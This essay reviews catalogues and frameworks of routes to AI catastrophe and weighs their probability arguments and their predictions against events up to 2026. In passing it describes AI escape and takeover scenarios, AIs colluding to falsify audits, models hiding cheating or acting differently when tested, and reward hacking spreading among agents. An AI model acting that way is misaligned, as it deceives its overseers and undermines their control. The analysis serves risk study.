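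Turchin and Denkenberger added that AI safety has no simple solution, because each level of AI development needs its own safeguards. They also wrote that no single solution could cover every risk, but this doesn't follow from the number of routes, since one remedy can work against many of them. A reader of Sotala's 2016 blog posts had named two measures, neither of them simple, that might stop nearly all the routes: destroying all computers, and quickly building a friendly superintelligence that takes control of the world.

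Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities. They argued that the stakes justify taking superintelligence seriously even if there is only a small chance that it is possible. This gives a reason to study the danger without implying that disaster is likely, and none of these catalogues claimed that it is.

### What the argument needs

An argument that the risk of catastrophe is high because many routes lead to it needs four premises. Several routes must exist, each must be enough by itself to cause catastrophe, each must have a real chance of happening, and they must not all fail together.

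The catalogues make a good case that several routes to catastrophe exist, though a figure like the 648 combinations in Sotala's scheme shouldn't be read as a count of them. They make a weaker case that each route is enough to cause catastrophe, because many of the listed items, such as a hardware overhang, are only parts of a route. Sotala's alternatives are therefore options for steps within a chain, much like the OR gates below the AND gates at the top of Barrett and Baum's tree.

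Later writers also used disjunctive arguments for single steps in the case for catastrophe. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans, because any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. If that is right, the conclusion would hold even if the point about speed were refuted. But it establishes only that AI could outperform people, and a catastrophe also requires the AI to do something terrible with that ability.

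The catalogues offer little support for the premise that each route has a real chance of leading to catastrophe, since they mostly leave probabilities to later work. The total probability of catastrophe also depends heavily on how the routes are related, because that determines whether they would all fail to cause catastrophe together.

### Five routes at 10%

Suppose there are five routes, each with a 10% chance of happening.

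| How the routes are related | At least one happens | Two or more happen | At least one happens after people close one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 8% | 34% |
| All happen or none does | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Each rules out the others | 50% | 0% | 40% |

In the second row, all five depend on one uncertain condition and occur whenever it holds. In the last row, the chances add together.

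The total risk is highest when no two routes ever happen together, which means there is no overdetermination. It is lowest in the second row, where all five routes happen together whenever catastrophe occurs. Any one of them would have caused it, so closing just one would not reduce the risk. As long as each route keeps its 10% chance, more overlap between routes means more overdetermination but a lower total risk. Someone who argues that catastrophe is overdetermined has therefore not shown that it is likely.

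The 40% figure assumes that no other route replaces the closed one. That may be wrong if one AI's takeover is the only thing that stops a rival from taking over later. Preventing the first takeover would then let the rival succeed, and the total might stay near 50%.

Sotala wrote that the routes to a decisive advantage are not mutually exclusive, so their chances can't be added to get a total of 50%. They also share requirements, so they are unlikely to be fully independent. If all five need the same breakthrough, which has a 50% chance, and each then has an independent 20% chance, each route still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%, compared with 41% if the routes were fully independent.

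A measure that makes one route to catastrophe less likely can make another more likely. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that fear of some scenarios is a reason to restrict access to the most advanced models, while fear of concentrated power is a reason to distribute AI widely. If misuse and a seizure of power each had an independent 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the total chance would be 19%. Restrictions that cut the chance from misuse to 5% but raised the chance from a seizure of power to 16% would increase the total to about 20%.

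### Missing steps and missing countermeasures

Another reader of the 2016 posts complained that Sotala had left out many things that must happen in a certain way, as well as everything people could do in response. The reader compared the scenarios to a martial arts demonstration in which the attacker throws one punch and then freezes while the teacher shows how to counter it.

When Sotala asked which steps were missing, the reader listed ordinary software faults. An AI might crash, its stored memories might become inconsistent, or it might get stuck choosing between actions. An escape story requires either that no such fault interrupts the AI's first attempt, or that its operators repair it and switch it back on. Sotala then asked whether the reader was assuming that only one AI would ever try to escape, that its creators would never release it, and that it could not gain control while confined.

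Both had a point. If an escape takes 20 operations and each works 95% of the time, a single attempt succeeds only about 36% of the time. But if ten AIs each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. The attempts would probably not be independent, however, because people would guard the other AIs better after a failed escape.

On countermeasures, Sotala answered that the standard method is to work out what would happen without any intervention, and then look for the points where intervention would be easiest. Scenarios built this way can guide prevention, but they can't show that catastrophe is likely, because they leave out the efforts people would make to prevent it.

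### How a list changes its reader's estimates

In *Fault trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, and asked how often each would be responsible. People who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw the diagram without three branches that the first group had assigned a total of 39%. This second group should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%, and car mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

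Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this mistake. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which category a cause belonged to, or doubt the story that came with the diagram. The mistake came mainly from failing to think of the missing causes, and uncertainty about categories sometimes made it worse.

These findings are a good reason to compile catalogues. Someone who has heard only the story of an AI that escapes and takes over will probably give too little weight to other routes to catastrophe. The same mistake could affect estimates for the "other" boxes in Barrett and Baum's tree. But a catalogue of dangers leaves out most of the ways people might avert them, so its readers may give those ways too little weight.

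Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also found that people thought a branch more important when they saw it as two separate branches. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler found a similar effect when they asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. On average, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates were 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

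Dividing a category can make estimates better or worse. More than 90% of deaths were natural, so the separate estimates were closer to the truth for natural causes and further from it for unnatural ones. If a catalogue has the same effect on its readers, it could correct an error or create one, depending on the true risk, which nobody knows. Extra detail alone may matter less, since it had only small effects on people's judgments in the car study.

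### Carlsmith's six conditions

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimated the probability of a single chain of events. The chain has six conditions, and Carlsmith estimated the probability of each assuming that the earlier ones held. The EA Forum's entry on risk models uses the report as an example of a conjunctive model, because catastrophe requires all six of its conditions.

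| Condition, by 2070 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AIs that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| AIs that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some AIs seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
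| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Even 5% is very high for an existential catastrophe within 50 years, and it covers only part of the risk from AI, since it leaves out routes such as a dictator's use of an obedient AI.

Dividing a story into steps can bias an estimate downward, just as dividing a category can bias it upward. When people estimate the probability of a later step, they may not raise it enough to account for the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. If the first five of Carlsmith's figures were each ten percentage points higher, the product would more than double, to 12%.

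### Soares's list of things that must go right

Nate Soares of MIRI gave a far higher figure in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), putting the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting misuse. People had told him that this seemed to require humanity to hit a narrow target of catastrophe, and he answered that survival was the narrow target.

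The post lists three groups of things that have to go right. World conditions must leave at least one leading organization with enough time and a workable plan for using AGI to prevent disaster. Researchers must notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The organization must tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure and keep its technology from leaking. Failure at any of these could lead to ruin, which is why Soares calls ruin disjunctive.

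This is closer to a claim of overdetermination than anything in the catalogues. If survival requires ten things, each with an independent 80% chance of going right, humanity survives 11% of the time. In 62% of cases at least two things go wrong, so fixing one would not be enough.

The obvious objection is that the ten things are not independent. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent, in which case each thing has a 98% chance of going right, or incompetent, in which case each has a 62% chance. Each still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of survival rises from 11% to 41%. Soares accepted that the problems are correlated and that adding more of them to the list could not push the chance of survival below the chance that his low opinion of humanity's competence was wrong. His pessimism therefore depends mostly on that opinion. His main evidence for it was the response to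 COVID-19, including the US government's ban on private testing. That response shows how badly institutions can fail, but one pandemic is weak support for more than 90% confidence about a different problem.

One reader objected that the post never states a crucial premise, that an early AI which turned against humanity would win. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low standard to beat. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. This is a reason to expect AIs to become much better than people at reasoning. It is weaker evidence that an early AI would win a conflict, because an AI at war with humanity could not practise as AlphaGo Zero did, by playing millions of games under fixed rules.

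### Four ways to survive

One of Sotala's readers had suggested mapping the ways AI could go well. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, did something similar for survival. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
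- *Alignment*: powerful AIs have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable AIs that do want to.

Any one of these safeguards is enough to prevent destruction, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world where AIs govern and leave people free in their private lives. Each estimate assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, which allows for connections between the safeguards.

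| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5%, and that only someone with unreasonable confidence in survival could dismiss it. The table does not fully support these conclusions. Someone who gives each safeguard a 60% chance of working, slightly more than the moderate optimist does, gets a risk of 2.6%. Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge that the list of safeguards might be incomplete. A fifth safeguard with a 20% chance of working would reduce the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 5%.

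Their arguments against each safeguard matter more than the table. A plateau of a few decades would not be enough, because they are asking about the next few thousand years. A ban would need the cooperation of competitors who each gain by breaking it. AIs with no interest in humanity might leave, but companies would then build more useful and more dangerous ones. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. If it had an independent 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure in a thousand years would be about 63%. The long time horizon also means that their figures are not comparable with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070.

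Soares treats survival as requiring many things to go right, while Cappelen and colleagues treat destruction as requiring every way of surviving to fail. Both can be right, because each way of surviving may have many requirements of its own. Suppose each of the four ways has five independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met. Each way then works 33% of the time, and all four fail 20% of the time. If each way has ten requirements, all four fail 63% of the time. The form of the argument therefore does not settle whether the risk is high or low.

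The four safeguards can also work against one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system in 2030 stopping an AI that could destroy a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety advocates should work harder to turn any accident or near-accident into support for a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one saves lives immediately and may barely change the chance of a ban. Accidents are also an unreliable way to get a ban, because small ones are fairly likely but may change nothing, and one large enough to persuade every government might kill millions of people.

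## How risk frameworks of the 2020s reorganized the catalogues

Researchers kept listing routes to AI catastrophe after 2018, and at first the lists grew longer. An online list from 2019 named 26 sources of AI risk, which its compiler wrote down in a couple of hours. The compiler wanted a checklist complete enough that, if none of the listed things happened, humanity would have removed most of the existential risk from AI, as far as anyone could tell. By August 2021, the list had nine more entries.

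Many entries repeat ones from the early catalogues, including races, extortion between AIs, mind crime, and an accidental minus sign in an AI's goal. Others, such as the "inner optimizer", come from newer thinking about machine learning. An inner optimizer is a learned program that pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. If developers train an AI to find the exits of mazes in which every exit is green, it might learn to look for green things instead. The list also includes several philosophical mistakes, such as fixing people's present moral views in an AI forever, since an AI given people's moral views in 1700 might still be protecting slavery.

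The compiler wanted to stress that AI risk is disjunctive, but acknowledged that some entries are causes or special cases of others. For example, the second entry, a lack of global coordination, leads to the first, a lack of time for safety research. The compiler suggested turning a complete list into a graph. Barrett and Baum had already made such a graph for one family of scenarios.

### Extinction without superintelligence

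Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, separated disasters from the social conditions that make them more likely. Their report, written for AI researchers, covers only human extinction. It starts from "prepotent" AI, meaning technology that transforms the world on a global scale and that humanity cannot stop or reverse once it is in use. Such an AI would not have to be superintelligent, since the ability to copy itself quickly or skill at handling people might be enough. This idea resembles Sotala's crucial capabilities, but the report's references include Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Shulman, not Sotala.

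They also make their own disjunctive argument. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. A prepotent AI would change the Earth, and many kinds of change would eventually destroy something people need. Each way of making the Earth uninhabitable is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs is much higher.

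These dangers are linked, however, because an AI that reliably protected human life would prevent all of them. Critch and Krueger accept that careful work could make a prepotent AI survivable. Their argument applies most strongly to developers who make no such effort, and it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build a prepotent AI.

To classify the ways people might deploy an AI that humanity could not survive, Critch and Krueger ask a series of questions about its developers:

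1. Was no single team mainly responsible for the AI?
2. If one team was, did it fail to see that the AI would be unstoppable?
3. If it saw that, did it fail to see that humanity could not survive the AI?
4. If it saw both dangers, did the AI go into use without its permission?

If the answer to all four questions is no, the team deployed the AI voluntarily, out of indifference, malice or confusion. Malevolent design, which Yampolskiy had ranked first, falls under this type, the last of five.

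The questions stop at the first yes, so every case fits exactly one type. That makes the scheme complete, but it hides overdetermination. A team that misjudged both the power and the goals of its AI would count only under the second question, even if correcting the mistake counted there left the other in place.

The second tier consists of social conditions, and Critch and Krueger do not claim that it is complete. It contains unsafe races, the economic displacement of humans, human "enfeeblement", and poor public discussion of the danger. Enfeeblement means that people become physically or mentally weaker as machines do more for them, which makes them worse at managing dangerous technology. For races, Critch and Krueger cite the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

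They also paid more attention than most earlier writers to the number of people and AIs involved. Once somebody learns to make one powerful AI serve one person, others will want to share it, buy copies or build their own. Success with a single AI may therefore quickly lead to many AIs whose interactions nobody has studied.

They left out disasters that stop short of extinction, weapons that AI helps people invent, and futures in which humans survive but live badly. Extinction is easier to define and agree about, which is a sensible reason for a technical report to concentrate on it, but this choice excludes an AI that kills a billion people and most s-risks.

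### Seven takeover stories

By 2021, writers had described at least seven versions of an AI takeover. A comparison published that year distinguished them by whether AI abilities jumped suddenly, whether one AI or many took over, and what goals the AIs had and how they got them. The comparison cites similar work by Sotala as part of its inspiration. Sotala's scheme had already included the number of AIs and both fast and slow sources of capability.

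The third question reflects the newer interest in training. In an "outer" failure, developers reward the wrong thing and the AI learns to pursue it. In an "inner" failure, the AI learns to pursue something other than what they rewarded. If a company trains an AI to increase reported profit, an outer failure might be that the AI falsifies the accounts. An inner failure might be that the AI learns to avoid being switched off, and runs the company honestly only until it can resist.

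The difference affects how much warning people get. An AI that must keep the accounts looking good needs considerable skill to take over unnoticed, and may cause smaller scandals first. For example, a factory's AI might collude with the auditors' AI to report nonexistent revenue. People would then improve the audits, which might solve the problem or only postpone it until the AIs were more capable.

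Some of Sotala's scheme disappeared. In the five slower stories, institutions put AIs to work throughout the economy, so there is little need to explain how one escapes confinement. All seven stories involve general AIs that pursue long-term goals. The compilers wrote that takeovers by narrower AIs seemed to have received little discussion, although Sotala had covered something close to this in 2018 with the concept of crucial capabilities.

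They did borrow Sotala's term "major strategic advantage" when commenting on how large a lead an AI would need. Their example was Hitler, who controlled a tiny fraction of the world's resources in 1920 but 20 years later had enough power to cause more than ten million deaths. His rise is a good reason to doubt that an AI must start with a large share of the world's wealth or computers. But Hitler had millions of followers, whom an AI would have to recruit or replace.

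### What researchers considered likely

The early catalogues mostly left out probabilities. In August 2020, a survey asked 135 researchers on AI safety and governance to supply some, and 75 replied. They were to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% among five scenarios and "other":

- a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- many AIs that training has accidentally made influence-seeking turn against people
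- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future
- AI developments lead to a catastrophic war between humans
- people deliberately misuse AI outside such a war

The second and third of the five scenarios are Christiano's two failures. The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Researchers as a group therefore spread the probability almost evenly, but most individuals did not. Nearly two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the options, and for every scenario at least one respondent gave 70% or more.

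An even average can hide this kind of disagreement. If five researchers each gave 80% to a different scenario and 5% to each of the others, every scenario would average 20%. The respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who gave 20% to the first scenario but put the total risk at 5% would think that scenario had a 1% chance of happening. The survey can't measure overdetermination either, because its definitions made the scenarios mutually exclusive. The easy-to-measure scenario, for example, excluded cases in which either of the first two also occurred. Respondents had to assign a catastrophe to one scenario even if two would each have been enough to cause it.

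Respondents gave "other" more weight than any named scenario, although people usually give too little weight to causes that a diagram leaves out. Some described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up, though several were variations on the named ones. The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI since entering the field. They may have come to find it less plausible, or only to expect that something else would happen first.

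### Sorting by accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) shifted the focus from extinction to society-wide harm. It classified harms by who is accountable, again using questions that assign each case to exactly one type.

| Type | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is mainly accountable for the AI | Many firms' trading programs together crash the stock market |
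| Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major effect on society | A company generates hate speech to test its filters, and the text leaks |
| Worse than expected | The creators expected a major effect but no substantial risk | An email assistant learns that anxious users accept more of its suggestions |
| Willful indifference | The creators expected harm but did not intend it | A company keeps a profitable system that harms its users |
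| Criminal weaponization | Creators outside government intended harm | Criminals adapt delivery drones to carry explosives |
| State weaponization | A state intended harm | An army uses drones for mass killing |

Critch and Russell cite Yampolskiy's taxonomy as useful but incomplete, because it assumes that an AI's creators share one intention. The criticism is fair for cases like the 2010 stock market crash, where many companies had built the trading programs involved for their own purposes and nobody had planned the combined result. Critch and Russell add that a taxonomy can be complete and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month.

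They compare their method to fault tree analysis but don't cite Barrett and Baum. Their tree sorts disasters by type instead of tracing the combinations of events that cause them, so it has no AND gates and can't show which single safeguard would have prevented a disaster.

Sorting by accountability is hard in practice because outsiders may not know what the creators expected. The email assistant belongs under "worse than expected" if its makers were surprised, but under "willful indifference" if they knew about the harm and continued, and the makers would have good reason to claim surprise. Still, the distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since better testing helps honest developers, while indifferent ones need outside audits and enforceable rules.

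The longest story in Critch and Russell's paper is the "production web", in which companies automate their management and then their workforce. Fully automated companies negotiate faster than those with human staff, so they prefer to trade with one another. Eventually firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply everything the others need. People get richer at first, but later they cannot tell whether the companies serve them or appease them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by then are too well protected for people to shut them down.

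The story closely resembles Alexander's automated economy, though Critch and Russell do not cite it. Companies in Alexander's version form a closed loop by accident, and this story improves on that by giving them a reason, their preference for fast trading partners. The weakest step is the last, in which governments fail to act as water and farmland run out. Critch and Russell point to the oil and tobacco industries, which people built and then found very hard to regulate. Those industries did great harm for decades, but they could not have kept running if everyone had stopped working for them.

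### A few broad classes

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes several other schemes from the 2020s that reduced the list to a few broad classes. One from 2023 has four classes: malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report has three: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which arise from the wide use of AI across society.

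Organizational risks, the most distinctive of these classes, concern accidents that human error and complicated systems make more likely. They can also combine with the other classes. For example, a race might lead a company to spend less on security, so that its AI leaks and a malicious person obtains it. This route involves three of the four classes, and better security could block it even if the race continued.

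The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two types of existential risk, decisive and accumulative. A decisive catastrophe comes from one overwhelming event, such as a takeover. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. For example, years of AI-written disinformation and attacks on banks might leave a country unable to cope with a failed harvest. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow loss of control that needs no such shock, because people lose their economic role and then their influence.

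*The AI risk repository* still classifies risks by cause, using a scheme developed from Yampolskiy's. It separates three questions that his table partly combined: whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether they intended it, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Deliberate harm by an AI after deployment therefore differs from the same harm by a person only in who caused it.

The repository also drew on a much wider group of writers than the early cataloguers, who mostly knew one another. Its sources include Critch and Russell's paper and documents from Google DeepMind, Salesforce, the AI governance company Credo AI and a laboratory in China. Agreement among such different writers is somewhat better evidence that a risk deserves attention, although they may have read the same earlier work.

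### Seven dimensions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* returns to something like Sotala's method and describes each risk along several dimensions. There are seven:

- *Intent*: does anyone mean to do harm?
- *Competency*: does the harm come from an AI's abilities or from its failures?
- *Entity*: does it come from people, an AI or both?
- *Polarity*: is one agent responsible, or do several interact?
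- *Linearity*: does the harm follow a simple chain, or involve feedback?
- *Reach*: does it stay among those directly involved, or spread to others?
- *Order*: is it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier one?

The paper applies these to six risks. Three are included because leading AI companies already test for related abilities: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. The other three are gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.

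Each risk also has a historical comparison. For sudden loss of control, it is the 1973 coup in Chile, when the armed forces overthrew an elected government that could do little to stop them. For gradual loss, it is the 2010 stock market crash, which took minutes but followed years of growth in automated trading. These comparisons make the routes easier to picture, but they are weak evidence about AI, since people carried out the coup and the market recovered most of its losses within half an hour.

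Some of the labels are hard to defend. The paper classes the reach of an engineered pandemic and of human extinction as "internalized", meaning that the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved, though almost everyone who died would be a bystander. It labels the competency of gradual loss of control "variable" in one place and "competent" in another. Dimensions can show that two risks need similar safeguards, but only if different people would assign the same labels.

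### What happened to the early routes

The table matches some early ideas with ideas in later frameworks. "Cited" means the later work refers to the earlier one, and "similar" means only that the ideas resemble each other.

| Early idea | Later version | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's causes and stages | Classification by cause in *The AI risk repository* | Cited as its starting point |
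| Yampolskiy's deliberate and mistaken harm | Types based on the creators' intentions in Critch and Russell | Cited and criticized |
| Sotala's dimensions of a takeover | The 2021 comparison of seven stories | Cited as an inspiration |
| The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Unsafe development races in Critch and Krueger | Cited |
| Turchin and Denkenberger's two axes | Seven dimensions in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Cited, but the dimensions differ |
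| Alexander's automated economy | The production web | Similar |
| Sotala's gradual takeover | Gradual loss of control | Similar |
| Sotala's crucial capabilities | Biological, cyber and manipulation risks in European rules | Similar |
| Mind crime and extortion between AIs | Entries in the 2019 list, but no class of their own in the later schemes | Similar, then mostly dropped |
| Hostile alien signals, cosmic rays and AIs that halt for philosophical reasons | None | Dropped |

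A resemblance to Sotala's or Turchin's work does not show that a later writer had read it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky influenced both the early cataloguers and many later writers, and different people may also have thought of the same ideas independently.

### From persuasion to regulation

One important purpose of the early catalogues was to persuade skeptics that refuting one scenario did not refute the danger, and even an unlikely route could help make that point. Regulators and companies, however, need to know what to test, who should test it and what to do if the result is bad, and a long list of remote possibilities helps them little.

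*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reports that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft generally include tests for particular capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas of consensus: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behavior. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from March 2025, names four systemic risks: cyber offense, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

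Three of the four match the crucial capabilities that Sotala discussed in 2018: biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. The main difference is that Sotala asked what skills would let an AI threaten humanity by itself, while most of the tests measure whether an AI would help a person do so. One test can serve both purposes, since a model that can plan a biological attack for a terrorist could also plan one for itself. The safeguards differ, however, because checking customers' identities may stop the terrorist but does nothing about an AI that acts on its own.

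Governments have not settled on one list. China's 2024 framework separates risks inherent in AI from risks in its applications, including "cognitive" and ethical risks. The main American risk management framework describes what makes an AI trustworthy but does not prescribe particular types of risk.

Dropping the remote scenarios was reasonable because a company can test whether its model helps people make a pathogen, but it cannot test whether the model's distant successor will shut down after deciding that nothing matters. Those scenarios may still be possible, so a list that omits them should not serve as an estimate of the total risk.

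Leaving out slow erosion is harder to justify, since it is neither a remote risk nor a rare one in the literature. Neither the industry list nor the European draft gives it a separate class. It fits badly into rules for developers because it starts with an AI that does many jobs well, which is what customers want. The safeguards would have to come later, in how society uses AI and supports people who lose their work. Critch and Russell proposed institutions that would monitor how algorithms interact around the world and check that people could still redirect or shut down the automated economy. They compared this to food safety, where a regulator can detect traces of lead that no individual diner would notice. No single company could monitor the whole economy, since each would see only its own part.

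## What the catalogues foresaw and missed about language models

Most of the early catalogues appeared before language models, programs that learn to predict text, could do much useful work. By December 2026 these models could hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks, and more than a billion people used AI. Much of the catalogues' content can now be compared with what happened.

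A statement deserves credit as a prediction only if events could have proved it wrong. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker offered the rule that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X, and predicted that joke-writing software would sometimes fail to be funny. It is hard to imagine a future that would have refuted this. Yampolskiy took more of a risk in the taxonomy when he called it "quite likely" that AI would become off-the-shelf software that needed only goals from the user. That would have been wrong if engineers in 2026 still had to build a separate AI for each job.

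Most statements in the catalogues are about what "may" or "could" happen, so they are hard to refute. They deserve some credit if the thing happened roughly as described, and less if it had already happened when the author wrote. The table marks omissions separately because leaving something out is a different failure from predicting it wrongly.

| Statement or emphasis | Source | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
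|---|---|---|---|
| Users will need only to add goals to ready-made AI | Yampolskiy | People give general-purpose models tasks in ordinary language | Hit |
| Hackers will probably try to take over AI systems for gain | Yampolskiy | Thieves used an AI tool inside the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | Hit |
| AIs that are safe alone may be dangerous in groups | Yampolskiy | Agents that rarely cheated alone copied cheats from teammates | Hit, in experiments |
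| AI that learns from bad examples may behave badly | Yampolskiy | Models that learned to cheat on some tasks also cheated on others | Hit, but partly known already |
| Competition will push firms to give AI autonomy while it is still narrow | Sotala | Firms use autonomous agents widely, but the agents are not narrow | Partial hit |
| AI will write convincing phishing messages and help viruses spread | Turchin and Denkenberger | Criminals use AI to deceive people, but no AI virus has caused a global disaster | Partial hit |
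| AI may be dangerous before it is superintelligent | Sotala | AI has played a part in large thefts, but not in a catastrophe | Partial hit |
| An AI may pass tests while hiding its aims | Yampolskiy | Some models hid cheating or behaved differently in tests | Partial hit, at an earlier stage than expected |
| AI entertainment may become addictive | Turchin and Denkenberger | Some people rely emotionally on chatbots | Partial hit |
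| Powerful AI may come from a copied brain or a self-improving seed | Barrett and Baum | Models gained broad ability by learning from human text | Omission |
| Computing power may outrun software | Sotala | Progress has depended on enormous computing budgets | Miss for training, partial hit for copies |
| A powerful AI will have to escape from confinement | Turchin and Denkenberger | Companies gave the public access before any takeoff | Miss so far |

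### Ready-made agents

The "just add goals" prediction is the clearest success. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on 20,111 AI agents without training a new model. Each agent was a copy of a model that a company had already released, with written instructions added. A small business can now use the same model to handle invoices and write a website by changing the instructions.

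Yampolskiy expected such software to make deliberate harm easier, and there is some evidence that it has. Fortune (2026) reported that North Korean job applicants used AI to give themselves American accents during live interviews. According to the OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), thieves had stolen more than $600 million in cryptocurrency by late April, and groups linked to North Korea had used AI for deception and to search for security flaws. That summary is machine-written and doesn't separate what AI contributed from what the thieves could have done without it.

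The prediction about competition is harder to judge. Sotala expected competitive pressure to give AI autonomy to appear while AI was still "comfortably narrow", and to grow as AI became more general. He underestimated how general AI would be at that first stage. Firms did automate narrow jobs such as trading, but the agents that spread through offices in 2025 and 2026 could already write, program and plan. Vaid describes agents that act with little human direction as ubiquitous in modern work, and says the use of agents in groups rose sharply in 2026.

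Competition may not have caused this growth, since a firm with no rivals would also use agents if they saved money. A better test would compare how much authority similar firms give AI in markets with many competitors and in markets with few. Sotala also expected startups to take more risks than established companies. Testing that would require comparing the two groups, though one large company's AI tool has already played a part in a disaster.

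### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarizes the company's account of how they did it:

1. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
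2. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, heard from a supposed project director at a company that did not exist. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software.
3. On October 20, the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency, and they then moved on to others.

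This fits Yampolskiy's warning that hackers would try to take over AI systems "to extract some direct benefit". The warning would have been wrong if criminals had ignored these systems and attacked only ordinary software.

The theft is weaker evidence that AI made the crime possible. The fake interview and the stolen credentials also mattered. How much difference the AI made depends on whether the attackers could have reached the two developers' systems in some other way. If their chance of reaching those systems was 80% without the tool and 90% with it, the tool raised that chance by only an eighth.

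Automation is also easily mistaken for AI. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the thieves moved the money through thousands of seemingly automated transactions, which an ordinary script could have carried out. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denied the accusation.

Sotala had pointed out that dangerous skills can support one another, for example when a cyberattack yields information that helps manipulate people. The Binance thieves combined hacking and manipulation in this way. But they were people using an AI tool, and Sotala was mainly concerned with an AI doing such things for its own ends.

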